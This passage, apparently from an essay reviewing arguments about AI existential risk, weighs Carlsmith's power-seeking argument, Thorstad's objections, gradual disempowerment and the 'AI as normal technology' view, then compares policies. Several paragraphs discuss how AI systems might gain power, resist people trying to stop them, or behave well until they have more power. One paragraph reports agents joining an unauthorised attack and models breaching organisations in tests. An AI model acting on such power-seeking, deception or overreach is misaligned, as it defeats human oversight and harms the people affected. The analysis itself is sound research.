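On the other side, he notes that people have avoided human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. All this shows only that a slow catastrophe is possible. Carlsmith himself thinks it more likely than not that people would keep control, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

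Thorstad's doubt that AI systems would be able to cause an existential catastrophe is harder to answer. Bostrom's superintelligence has extraordinary powers, whereas Carlsmith's systems have to rely on things like hacking, money, persuasion and access to weapons. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Showing that AI could cause financial disasters or misfire weapons is therefore not enough to show that it poses an existential risk.

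The nuclear comparison isn't decisive. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking AI system, unlike radioactive contamination, would work against people trying to deal with it. AI could also disempower people without killing them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to help invent weapons that don't yet exist. But these points only explain why the comparison might fail. Carlsmith lists ways in which AI systems could gain power, but he emphasises that each could meet serious obstacles, including defences run by other AI systems, and he doesn't show that the power-seeking systems would overcome them.

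Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer, because their scenario only requires AI to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people can, not to defeat anyone. That would plausibly be enough for relative disempowerment. But for people to become unable to feed themselves, governments would also have to fail at redistribution for a long time, which Kulveit and colleagues describe without showing that it is likely. This challenge holds against claims of extinction but is much weaker against claims that people could lose control.

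AI can do real harm without being superintelligent. In July 2026, according to METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither case shows that such systems could hold on to power once people tried to stop them, let alone cause a catastrophe.

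Thorstad's remaining objection is that the risk may not be urgent. If the danger is decades away, safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for whatever replaces it, and later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem. But ordinary progress needn't be slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and their conservative scenario for what happens after that doesn't involve an intelligence explosion.

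Some measures also become harder with time. Rivals may agree to share power before they know who will have the most advanced AI, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people must protect their influence while they still have some. These replies make a good case for acting early on laws and institutions. They are less persuasive for technical research that would work only on present systems, where Thorstad's point about obsolescence holds.

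### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for expecting society to cope, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could change the world as much as electricity did, but argue that the change will take decades, because developers have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations then have to rebuild their work around them. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, since owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines first. In areas such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

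Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A very capable system can do only what people give it the access and authority to do, and they will normally want to see it succeed at minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a machine followed instructions so literally that it caused disasters, people would notice the flaw long before they put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to attempts to stop AI from spreading. By resilience they mean policies that limit damage and help society recover, whatever form the danger takes.

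This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a system's effect on the world directly from its test scores. It bears on the later premises of Carlsmith's argument, which require people to give dangerous systems access and then fail to take it back. It also weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's case, because inventions can't disrupt much until people adopt them.

Critics reply that adoption isn't always slow. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, that many professionals began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. AI laboratories can also adopt their own systems quickly, as Anthropic did when it handed most of its coding to Claude. Some dangers don't depend on wide adoption, because a single user can do harm with a new weapon.

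Competition is a more general problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect cautious organisations to keep people in charge because mistakes have serious consequences. Kulveit and colleagues expect keeping people in charge to become a competitive disadvantage once AI makes better decisions than they do. In that case, slow adoption would delay the loss of human influence without preventing it, and there may never be an obvious moment to stop because each step looks sensible. Testing AI on minor tasks first also offers limited protection, since it works well against an incompetent system but poorly against one that behaves well until it has more power.

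The disagreement narrows when both sides specify what kind of AI they mean. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with *AI 2027* that "strong AGI", a much more general kind of AI than exists today, would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Their case is therefore mainly a reason to expect time to adapt before AI reaches that level, and it is less reassuring about what happens afterwards.

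### What each case implies for policy

The strong version, the weak version and ordinary progress call for different policies, mainly because they leave different amounts of time.

| | Strong version | Weak version only | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Little or none once growth is under way | Months or a few years during the burst, perhaps with a pause afterwards | Years or decades, although new technology may arrive quickly |
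| Who must act | The leading laboratories, and governments able to stop them | The same, along with those who run defences, such as software companies and health agencies | Legislatures, courts, regulators, employers and voters, as well as laboratories |
| Can people correct mistakes? | Probably not, if a faulty system gains a decisive lead | Often, unless the damage is permanent or someone uses the burst to seize power | Usually, until people lose the influence they need to do it |

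Under the strong version, a law that a parliament starts drafting when growth takes off will come too late, so governments would have to decide in advance what triggers a halt and who can order one. The weak version leaves time for decisions during the burst, but only by bodies that already have the staff and legal authority to act within weeks. These bodies would have to move faster than institutions usually do. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even during the Covid pandemic, a key US meeting on approving a vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

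Ordinary progress lets regulators see what goes wrong with one generation of AI and change the rules for the next, which fits the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But nobody can tell when the time to act will run out. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that happens when governments and companies no longer need their citizens and workers, which could come about without any dramatic event.

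Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to redistribute profits above a certain level. Thorstad says these clauses would be among the most important policies in the world if the singularity hypothesis were true, but less urgent if AI develops more slowly. That is reasonable if their purpose is to deal with sudden, enormous profits. But redistribution also matters under ordinary progress if people are gradually losing their wages and bargaining power, and the promise has to be enforceable before they lose the means to enforce it.

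Some of the measures that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose would help however fast AI improves. They want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, so that no single government or company can control advanced AI. They also want officials to start using AI for advice and negotiation early, because an institution that has never used such tools will struggle to adopt them in a crisis.
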